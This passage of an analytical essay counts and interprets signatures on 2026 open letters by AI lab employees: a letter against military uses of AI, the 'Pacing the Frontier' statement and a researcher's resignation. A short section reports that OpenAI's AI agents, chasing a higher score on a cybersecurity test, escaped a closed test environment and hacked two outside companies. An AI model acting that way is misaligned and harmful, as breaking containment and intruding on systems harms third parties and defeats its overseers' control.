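| 10 March | not reported | not reported | nearly 900 |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the total at nearly 1,000, without a split by company.

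Signers had to prove they held a Google or OpenAI email address, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*. Clubic and Lee both reported that former employees could sign too, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The counts from 28 February and the following Monday, however, list all the signers as current staff. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

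Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that about half of the signers withheld their names from the public. In akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 24% of the first-day signers did so. Anonymity also protects people who would rather not sign, because colleagues cannot tell who chose not to. An anonymous signature on the solidarity letter is therefore better evidence of agreement than a named one on the 2023 letter to OpenAI's board, if the organisers' checks worked.

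If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, its 96 signers were 2.1% of the staff. Google's 691 signers were 0.4% of its staff of about 187,000, most of whom do not work on AI. If all 691 had worked at Google DeepMind, and it had 6,000 employees, they would have been 12% of that lab.

### What the companies did

At first, signers were not clearly defying their managers, and they had some encouragement from company leaders that the OpenAI employees who signed the SB 1047 letter lacked. TechCrunch's *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* reported that Altman had told CNBC he did not personally think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act, and that a spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder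 reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to him separately to ask for the same limits.

OpenAI nevertheless made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February that OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts covering all lawful purposes. OpenAI officially kept its restrictions on weapons and mass surveillance, but Clubic noted doubts about how well they would hold if the law changed. Altman later called the deal rushed, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and two OpenAI researchers publicly criticised it. The number of OpenAI signatories rose by only three between Saturday and Monday, while Google's rose by 118. Once the company had made the deal, some OpenAI employees may have seen no point in asking it to refuse, or may have been less willing to oppose it.

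The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and employees of rival companies signed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Alex Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean was one of them.

Later, more than 560 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, because it could be put to harmful uses without their knowledge. The signers included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Turner, who tried to stop the deal from inside the company, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, but that it then quietly signed.

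### A yardstick for the risk letters

Lab staff can organise in a few days when they want to, so a low number of signatures on a risk letter needs some other explanation, such as disagreement with the text, the personal consequences of signing, or how the organisers looked for signatories.

The contrast is sharpest with the 2025 superintelligence statement, which only four people at OpenAI had signed by November 2025. The military letter had 96 OpenAI signatures a few months later. Even if half of those 96 people had refused to sign by name, 48 would remain, twelve times as many. Staff growth cannot explain a gap that large. But the military letter came from people inside the two companies, and it asked their leaders to keep a policy the leaders claimed to share, not to give up their central goal.

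For other risk letters, the gap largely disappears when signers are measured as a share of staff. The 15 OpenAI employees who signed for SB 1047 were 0.9% of a much smaller staff, a little under half the military letter's rate. The 29 who signed the extinction statement were probably between 4% and 7% of staff, a higher rate than the military letter's, even though the extinction statement did not allow anonymous signatures. By this measure, OpenAI's staff were at least as willing to endorse a mild sentence about extinction as a demand about surveillance and weapons.

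One objection to this yardstick is that military work has long caused protest at technology companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire and published principles on the use of AI. Nearly 1,000 Google employees had also signed an earlier letter about immigration contracts, according to WrittenlyHub. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that other tech workers linked the two causes in a letter during the Anthropic dispute. Google's organisers therefore had experienced colleagues and a past success to draw on, which someone organising a letter about superintelligence there would have lacked.

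Two other cases weaken the objection but don't remove it. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning that the company's AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). The letter was not mainly about war, but jobs and the climate are also familiar causes, and the signers were a small share of Amazon's well over a million employees. The 2023 letter to OpenAI's board had almost no precedent, yet 97% of staff signed it, though they had a share sale at stake, which few signers of risk letters would have.

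The objection probably explains part of Google's count and a smaller part of OpenAI's, because OpenAI had no earlier protest like the one over Maven. A better test would be a letter about severe AI risk that lab employees could sign with their managers' approval. *Pacing the Frontier* came close to that in July 2026, and it drew more signers than the military letter.

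## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement: who signed and on what terms

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published a statement asking only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, including the design of their successors.

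In two short paragraphs before its request, *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It says that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

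Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers do not ask any company to slow down now. They also don't mention extinction, describe the tools or suggest who would decide when to use them. They say that the companies believe automation may be close, so someone who expects it to take twenty years could agree with every sentence. However, a signer has to accept that losing control of AI is a real risk and that the US government should help to prepare for it.

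### Who could sign, and who checked

The statement was open to employees of frontier AI companies. It had no category for former staff, who made up eight of the thirteen signers of the right-to-warn letter. The organisers seem to have applied the employment requirement loosely, because the first-day list that akrolsmir copied includes a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

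Two other non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It is unclear how the organisers checked where signatories worked. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports 1,273 "verified signatories" but does not explain how they were verified, and it credits the statement with recommendations that the statement does not contain.

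The organisers knew who was behind some of the listed names. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had preferred his pseudonym, according to thezvi. Readers have to trust the organisers about the 267 signatures listed only as "Anonymous" with an employer.

### A list that was nearly full on its first day

The statement had 1,134 signers on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, put the number at about 1,337, but he may not have meant it as an exact count, since 1337 is also hacker slang for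 "elite".

If Clark's figure is roughly right, about 85% of the signers were on the list by the first evening, so the organisers must have collected most of the names privately beforehand. By contrast, almost half of the extinction statement's eventual signers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined two or more days after its launch.

This timing means that most OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed did so before their company had publicly approved the text, since both companies endorsed it only after it went live, as Notebookcheck reported. Some may have known that approval was coming, especially at OpenAI, which had helped write the statement. But if many employees had been waiting for permission, the list should have grown much faster once they had it.

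Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, are two of the best-known signatories. Neither was on the first-day list, but both had signed by 30 July.

### Signature rates at the four largest companies

The table uses the first-day list. Andrew Trask collected the headcounts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from LinkedIn on 28 July, and thezvi reprinted them. The headcount for all of Google is the one used for the military letter, and Meta's is an assumption.

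| Company | Signers | Share of the list | Anonymous | Headcount | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 128 (24%) | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 58 (18%) | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google, if all signers were at DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 67 (35%) | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Google, whole company | 191 | 17% | 67 (35%) | 187,000 | 0.1% |
| Meta, whole company | 62 | 5% | 11 (18%) | 75,000 | 0.1% |
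| Other employers | 18 | 2% | 3 | not reported | unknown |

Three of the 18 people in the last row belong in the rows above. The website gave their employers as Google DeepMind, Meta AI and the OpenAI Foundation, so a count by exact name missed them. Of the other 15, six worked at Thinking Machines and three at Inherent, a new lab in London. No one from xAI was on the first-day list, but Le360 listed xAI among the signers' employers two days later.

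LinkedIn headcounts rely on people's profiles, so they can include contractors and people who left months ago, and they leave out staff who don't use the site. If we used the 4,500 employees that the previous section assumed for the military letter instead of the LinkedIn figure, OpenAI's signature rate would be 7.3%, more than twice the rate in the table.

Google's rate is almost twenty times higher if the eligible pool is Google DeepMind instead of the whole company. But the rate for Google DeepMind must be below 1.9% on this headcount, because the website lists nearly all of these signers simply under "Google", and at least one of them works on security for media customers of Google Cloud. If half of the 191 worked at Google DeepMind, its rate was 0.9%. The company-wide rate is also flawed, because the 187,000 employees it counts include many people who have nothing to do with frontier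 models and may never have heard of the statement.

At Meta, a network engineer, a content producer and a software engineer in the virtual-reality division signed, so the statement was open to people outside AI research. The number of other Meta employees the organisers tried to reach is also unknown.

Most of the signers who gave a job title do technical work. At least nine worked in sales or "go to market" roles at Anthropic and OpenAI, and three were recruiters, one of whom hires safety researchers. The list also includes a lawyer and a labour economist. Business staff seem scarce for companies with so many customers, perhaps because the statement circulated mainly among technical teams. However, many signers gave only their employer's name, so the number of business staff could be much higher.

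### What it cost to sign

Anthropic employees who signed the statement were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. According to Axios, the company had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, so employees who signed in July were repeating a position that Anthropic had publicly held for almost eight weeks.

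OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, were on the first-day list. Sam Altman was not, although he told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Altman's missing signature is therefore not evidence that he disagreed with the text.

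Google and Meta did not endorse the statement at its launch. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment and that Meta declined to comment. Google employees still had some support from leadership, as Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, signed. Demis Hassabis did not sign on the first day, but he had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models.

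Meta's signers took the clearest risk. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg also told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". A junior engineer at Meta could point to Zhao's name if a manager objected, but could not have expected signing to please Zuckerberg. A signature from Meta is therefore better evidence of the signer's opinion than one from Anthropic.

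### Why a quarter stayed anonymous

Almost a quarter of the first-day signers, 267 of 1,134, withheld their names, about half the proportion on the military letter.

Fear of managers only partly explains why some signers stayed anonymous. Google, whose staff knew least about what their company thought, had the highest proportion of anonymous signers, about 35%. But if fear were the main reason, hardly any of Anthropic's signers should have been anonymous. About 24% were, compared with 18% at Meta, though Meta's figure covers only 11 people and its most frightened employees may not have signed.

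Other people can also make signing risky. An engineer may fear online attacks from strangers or hope to work someday for a company that dislikes such statements. The statement was addressed to an administration that had opposed international rules for AI, which could worry foreign employees whose visas depend on that administration. No one has surveyed the anonymous signers about their reasons, and some people simply prefer to keep their names off the internet.

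At Anthropic, 128 people signed anonymously, or 2.3% of its staff by LinkedIn headcount. That share is a more reliable minimum for sincere agreement at the company than the 9.6% who signed in total, because some of the total may have been following Amodei, the chief executive, and nobody signs anonymously to please him. At OpenAI, the 58 anonymous signers were about 0.6% of the staff.

### More concern, or an easier statement to sign?

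Ten times as many lab employees signed this statement as had signed the letter for SB 1047 less than two years earlier. Concern may have spread through the labs in that time, but the share of employees who signed supports this less than the totals do.

| Lab | Extinction statement, day after launch (May 2023) | SB 1047 letter (September 2024) | *Pacing the Frontier*, first day (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
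| Anthropic | 7% | below 15% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2% to 4% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Google DeepMind | just under 2% | 0.7% | at most 1.9% |

OpenAI's signing rate was three and a half times higher in 2026 than in 2024, but roughly the same as in 2023. The company's leaders supported the mild texts of 2023 and 2026, which required nothing of them, but in 2024 OpenAI publicly opposed the bill that the signers supported. Google DeepMind's rate may have followed a similar pattern. This is what one would expect if staff had been about equally worried throughout and had signed more readily when signing was safe.

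The comparison is rough. The 2023 rates rely on assumed headcounts, and OpenAI's 2026 rate would be well above its 2023 rate if calculated with 4,500 employees instead of 10,473. OpenAI was also mostly a research organisation in early 2023 and has since hired many people to sell and support its products. If these people rarely sign, the rate among researchers could have risen even though the rate for the whole company stayed steady. But only the 2026 statement was open to every employee, which should have raised the 2026 rate.

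The wording also made a difference. By November 2025, only 15 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Eight months later, 1,054 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Neither hiring nor a change of opinion could plausibly explain a seventyfold increase. The 2026 signers asked for the ability to slow down, and their managers approved of that request.

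Because the two statements were worded differently, Dean Ball could have rejected the 2025 statement and signed the 2026 one without changing his views. He had objected to the global body that the 2025 statement would need, but in 2026, as head of strategic futures at OpenAI, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to thezvi, Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

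thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, thinks that the organisers chose its words to attract as many signers as possible. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause", asked for preparation instead of action, and did not spell out the worst dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that this was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signers privately meant that AI might replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought that a clear demand for the option to stop would have lost many signers.

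If they are right, readers cannot tell from the statement how far its signers agree with each other. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who have both warned publicly of extinction, signed it as employees of Anthropic. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to do not want a pause. The statement lists these signers alongside Hubinger and Coxon without distinguishing their views.

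### The breach at Hugging Face

One week before the statement appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and paused some of OpenAI's training.

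Nolan thought that the breach had caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs, and at least one signer from Meta gave it as a reason for signing. The breach probably added signatures, but it is less likely to have started the campaign, because seven days is very little time to agree on a text and collect more than 1,100 names from rival companies. Soares assumed that several communications teams had fought over the wording, which would have taken longer. Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism also came more than a month before the breach.

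David Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence format of the extinction statement, guessed that many signers felt a general unease with several causes. The organisers could test the effect of the breach by publishing daily signature counts. A sharp rise after 21 July would suggest that news of the breach had persuaded people, though a reminder email sent around the same time could produce a similar rise.

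### People who had signed before

Three of the seven people who signed the right-to-warn letter by name in 2024 were also on the first-day list. Neel Nanda still worked at Google. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed in 2024 as former employees of OpenAI, were now at Anthropic. Todor Markov, who had supported the 2025 court brief against OpenAI's restructuring, was also at Anthropic. Saunders and Chris Olah had also signed the SB 1047 letter.

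Several signers of the 2023 extinction statement also signed the 2026 one, including Dario Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Samuel Bowman, all of Anthropic, and Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when he signed in 2023. For most of these repeat signers, the new signature adds little evidence of their views, because they had already endorsed something stronger or taken a greater risk. Saunders, for example, had testified against OpenAI, whereas in 2026 he agreed with his employer.

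Daniel Kokotajlo, who no longer works at a lab, was not eligible to sign and was not on the first-day list. He welcomed the statement, and it was a large part of why he became more hopeful in his forecasts of how the world will handle advanced AI.

Even if all 110 lab employees who signed the extinction statement had signed again in 2026, more than 1,000 of the first-day signers would have been other people. Those people were not necessarily newly worried about AI risk. Many had probably not worked at a lab in 2023, and others may have been worried for years without signing anything. Jan Leike, for example, did not sign the right-to-warn letter in 2024 despite his public complaint about safety at OpenAI, but he signed the 2026 statement as an Anthropic employee.

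### Whether the companies wanted it for themselves

Some critics think the statement serves the companies. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. The signers had already answered that a lab that stops alone will be overtaken by others. Nolan added that the labs want a neutral party to confirm that everyone has slowed down. Sinofsky has a point about Amodei and other executives, because OpenAI's pause after the breach shows that a company can stop some of its work for a while. His criticism doesn't apply to ordinary engineers, who can only resign or ask the company to stop.

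The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. That would be a strong objection to a pause by American companies only, but the signers asked for an international effort because they share this worry. His question is still a good reason to doubt that the effort will succeed.

The Next Web also reported a suspicion raised about most safety letters from large labs, that they want rules to keep smaller competitors out, but called it an unproven charge. The statement does not propose a licence or say which models a limit would cover, so nobody can yet tell which companies would gain. A limit on the most advanced models would hold back the leading labs first and let others catch up, but it could also protect the leading labs' position by sparing them an expensive race.

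The companies risked little by endorsing the statement. President Trump's administration had argued that international governance of AI would weaken the United States against China, so a company could support the request without expecting to be bound by the result. Willison reports that OpenAI also signed an open letter from Microsoft, Nvidia and others against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two positions are compatible, but pacing would be harder to enforce if people could modify powerful models on their own computers.

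Critics can also believe the labs are sincere but question their authority. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) accepts that frontier AI is dangerously powerful but wants a citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, to set its pace. An employee could agree with her and still sign, since the statement leaves open who would decide.

As in 2023, the charge of company interest applies mainly to the executives, and this time also to the endorsements. Many of the other signers own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, so a slowdown could make them poorer. It would also leave sales staff with fewer new models to sell. Meta employees could not expect the company to thank them for signing, and the 11 who signed anonymously also gave up any public credit.

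## What the Pacing the Frontier signers said they meant

Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 70 (about 6%) left a public comment, and akrolsmir copied all 70 comments. They range from five words by Ali Egal of Anthropic ("Think of all we love") to eight paragraphs by Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta. These comments are the best evidence of what the signers thought they were endorsing.

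### Sorting the comments

Many comments make several points. To count each one only once, take these groups in order and assign a comment to the first group it fits:

1. **Doubts or conditions:** the signer doubts that pacing would go well, or sets a limit on it that the statement does not contain.
2. **Extinction or loss of control:** the signer names human extinction, a disempowered humanity or uncontrollable AI as a danger.
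3. **Having the option:** the signer wants a way to slow down to exist, but does not ask for a slowdown now.
4. **Speed or racing:** the signer thinks that AI is advancing too fast or that competition is driving it, or asks for more time.

| Group | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts or conditions | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Extinction or loss of control | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
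| Having the option | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Speed or racing | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| None of these | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| All comments | 22 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 3 | 70 |

Another reader could reasonably get different totals, especially for extinction or loss of control. Three of the 15 comments in that group are borderline. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that AI has no off switch. His colleague Xerxes Dotiwalla wrote that nobody can yet test whether an AI will keep behaving well "when it matters", and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that progress could outrun "meaningful human oversight". Four comments from other groups could arguably be added. Luke Bennett of Anthropic, for example, fears "a very dark future" but doesn't describe it, and Michael Thiessen of Google wants the future to remain human. The total for extinction or loss of control could therefore range from 12 to 19.

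The order of the groups matters even more. Seven of the 15 comments about extinction or loss of control also complain about a race or competitive pressure, as do five of the ten about having the option. If the speed or racing group came first, it would grow from 19 comments to at least 31, and the extinction or loss of control group would shrink to eight or fewer. Racing is the most common complaint, but many of the people who make it also worry about worse outcomes, such as extinction or loss of control.

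The 18 comments that fit no group are mostly short appeals for cooperation or care. Teddy Lee of Anthropic wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives, and his colleague Joe Carlsmith only linked to an essay he had written on the subject. Toby Scales, who works on security at Google Cloud, objected to letting capital markets alone shape AI, and an anonymous Meta employee feared that people would use even moderately capable models to attack hospitals.

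### One text, many beliefs

Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager on Anthropic's operations staff, wrote that the industry wants to build things smarter than humans although nobody knows how to control them. She called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, an engineer or researcher at the same company, does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but he signed because automated research could make it so in the next couple of years. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks the most likely outcomes are good, but that catastrophe is likely enough to prepare for.

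Some signers had reservations about the request. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he opposes regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain, and he distrusts governments with such powerful technology. Song and Danny Sawyer of Google both feared that badly designed pacing could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing to pace. He thought the idea "worth serious consideration", which is less than the statement asks for.

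They also disagreed about what pacing would involve. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Vie McCoy, in a post that thezvi reprinted, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down means moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing research and development at a lower pace. At least one of the three would probably object if the US government used the tools they all asked for.

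The signers also disagreed about China. Thiessen thought China had shown that it wanted to collaborate on safety and that the United States should take up the offer. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with.

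The Decoder concluded from the comments that the signers disagree with each other. They do differ in their reasons and preferred policies, but none of the 70 rejects the statement's request. By contrast, some signers of the 2023 pause letter told interviewers that they did not want a pause at all.

### Why the count has no average risk behind it

None of the 70 comments gives a probability of disaster, though a few give dates for advances in AI. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety-testing platform at Meta, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years and doubts that the means of controlling it will be ready. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues are debating whether AI will advance "past our control in two years or four". A date for a capability doesn't show how much harm a signer expects from it, because someone can expect superhuman AI in three years and still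 think that people will probably handle it well.

The signers agreed that there is "a real risk" of losing control, but that could mean 1% or 50%, and their signatures don't show which they had in mind. Some have published figures elsewhere, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, but these don't show what the other signers think. Hadfield and Kratzer might well give much lower figures.

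thezvi wrote that the Pacing the Frontier letter unmistakably shows that many lab employees expect AI research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. The comments support the claim about expectations much better than the claim about terror. Three of the 70 commenters describe themselves as afraid, scared or terrified, or five if phrases such as "I fear that" count. But terrified people may not want to admit it in a petition to the government, so these numbers do not refute thezvi.

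### Who commented, and who was reading

Commenters were not a random sample of signers. Fourteen of Meta's 62 signers (23%) left a comment, compared with 8% at Google, 5% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. Meta's signers may have felt more need to explain themselves because their company had not endorsed the text. This imbalance barely affects the totals. At the four largest companies, 22% of comments named extinction or loss of control, or 19% when each company is weighted by its number of signers. People with strong or unusual views may also have been more likely to comment, and weighting cannot correct for that.

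Sixty-five of the commenters gave their names. The *Pacing the Frontier* website says that all comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added his own disclaimer, but managers and colleagues could still read the comments. Anonymous signers had more freedom to be blunt, but only 2% of them commented, compared with about 7% of named signers. Two of the five anonymous comments are about extinction or loss of control. That is a higher proportion than among the named comments, but five comments are too few to show a difference.

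Four of the 15 comments from OpenAI express a doubt or set a condition, while none from Anthropic do. Anthropic's staff may have had fewer reservations, or some of them may not have wanted to quibble in public with a text that their chief executive had signed. Swante Scholz of Google was less cautious about his employer, writing under his own name that he worries it is contributing to a race that makes existential risks much more likely.

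A mild comment can also come from someone with stronger views. Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society" and that the ability to slow down seemed prudent. Under the sorting rule, he counts as wanting only the option to slow down. But in 2023 he had signed the statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Neel Nanda of Google wrote online that having the option was "obviously good". He did not mention extinction, but the right-to-warn letter he signed in 2024 did. Comments are therefore better evidence of the reasons people chose to give than of the worst outcome they fear.

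The organisers' choice of featured comments affects what a casual visitor sees. A later copy of the website, with 1,171 signers and 76 comments, features five comments directly below the statement, by John Schulman, Shengjia Zhao, Song, Laura Weidinger and Stephanie Chan. None of these comments mentions extinction. The site shows only the start of Song's comment, about how fast AI is advancing. Visitors have to expand it to read her warning that pacing is a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure".

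### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon appeared on the first-day list without a job title or comment. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

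Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares there don't start to vest until six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left with no shares and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to give up the Anthropic shares but also meant that the slowdown he was calling for could cost him money. Neither holding's value is public.

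Coxon asked for more than the statement did. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wanted companies to coordinate and thought even a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners in future. Many signers who stayed in their jobs wrote much the same about competition.

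An outsider would have seen little in Coxon's earlier career to distinguish him from the other signers. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, calling him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. A friend once tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on. He had worried about superintelligence for years and had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. The statement he signed in July asked the US government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible.

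His resignation is much stronger evidence of his beliefs than his signature. He gave up his job, his unvested shares and a career in the field, while his signature put him in agreement with his chief executive. Some AI boosters see the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in rules that favour the largest companies, but Coxon told the newspaper that he decided alone and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. Their help could explain why so many people read his post, but hardly why he gave up the shares. However, the resignation shows what he believed in September, and his fears may have grown since July.

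In the thread that Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces, Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, the public comments on the July statement probably understate how worried their writers are. Coxon had worked at two of the labs and could have heard such conversations, but he named nobody, and people often talk most about AI risk with colleagues who share their fears. His claim is also compatible with Hadfield's and Kratzer's views, since a person who puts the chance at 1% believes that AI "could" kill everyone.

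Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger, but Hubinger still works at Anthropic and believes that the company "is trying its best". The two signers had similar fears but made opposite decisions about whether to stay, so the hundreds of Anthropic signers who kept their jobs may include many who are as frightened as Coxon.

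## Lab staff compared with academics

Lab staff and academics both wrote to California's leaders about SB 1047 in August and September 2024, which makes the bill a good case for comparing them. Nearly all the lab employees who signed a letter about the bill supported it, while academics wrote both for and against it.

### Academics who supported the bill

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urged Newsom and legislative leaders to support the bill. They called it the "bare minimum" for regulating AI effectively, because companies would need no licence and would assess their own risks. They feared that people could use AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years without precautions. They did not mention extinction, although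 Bengio, Hinton and Russell had all signed the extinction statement the year before.

The four professors cited employees' accounts of "reckless" development as a reason to protect whistleblowers. Three of them had endorsed the right-to-warn letter in June, and Lessig had advised its signers. Because their view of how the labs behave came partly from lab staff, their letter does not independently confirm the employees' allegations.

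A larger group signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. One copy lists 81 people: 29 professors, 37 doctoral students, 7 postdoctoral researchers and 8 people in other posts, such as directors of research centres. All four signers of the 7 August letter also signed this one, so the two letters have 81 signers in total. Hinton, who used to work at Google, also signed the employees' letter.

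Many of the signers knew each other or had colleagues in common. Twenty-eight of the 81 were at the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell teaches. At least 14 of the 29 professors had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The letter was therefore probably more likely to reach academics who were already worried, just as letters inside the labs were more likely to reach worried staff. Some of the professors were not AI researchers; at least five teach law, and others work on physics or philosophy.

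The academics' letter is much longer than the employees' letter, and its signers took a position on several disputed points. They wrote that AI might enable mass harm, that voluntary commitments are not enough, and that developers should be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. They also rejected the argument that the science must mature before the state requires any safeguards. But they began by acknowledging "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address". A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but weaker evidence of which risks they feared or how much.

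### Academics and founders who opposed it

Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against SB 1047 in early August. The signers included professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted the statement in its own campaign against the bill but did not report how many people had signed. The researchers signed before Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, so some may have found the final version acceptable.

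The other text was the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. By mid-September it had about 224 signers (228 entries, with at least four people listed twice). Roughly 100 were investors or the founders, chief executives or chief technology officers of companies. Nine were professors and eight were students. Three worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm. Pillay and Booth (2024) reported in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* that the firm had set up a website urging citizens to write to the legislature against the bill.

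Five signers of the veto letter gave a frontier lab or its parent company as their employer: Lukasz Kaiser at OpenAI, three people at Meta and a software engineer at Google. Yann LeCun was both Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, but he signed as a professor. The table counts him as one because it follows the signers' own descriptions.

| Text | Position on the bill | Professors | Students | Current lab staff | All signers |
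|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four professors' letter | for | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Academics' letter | for | 29 | 37 | 0 | 81 |
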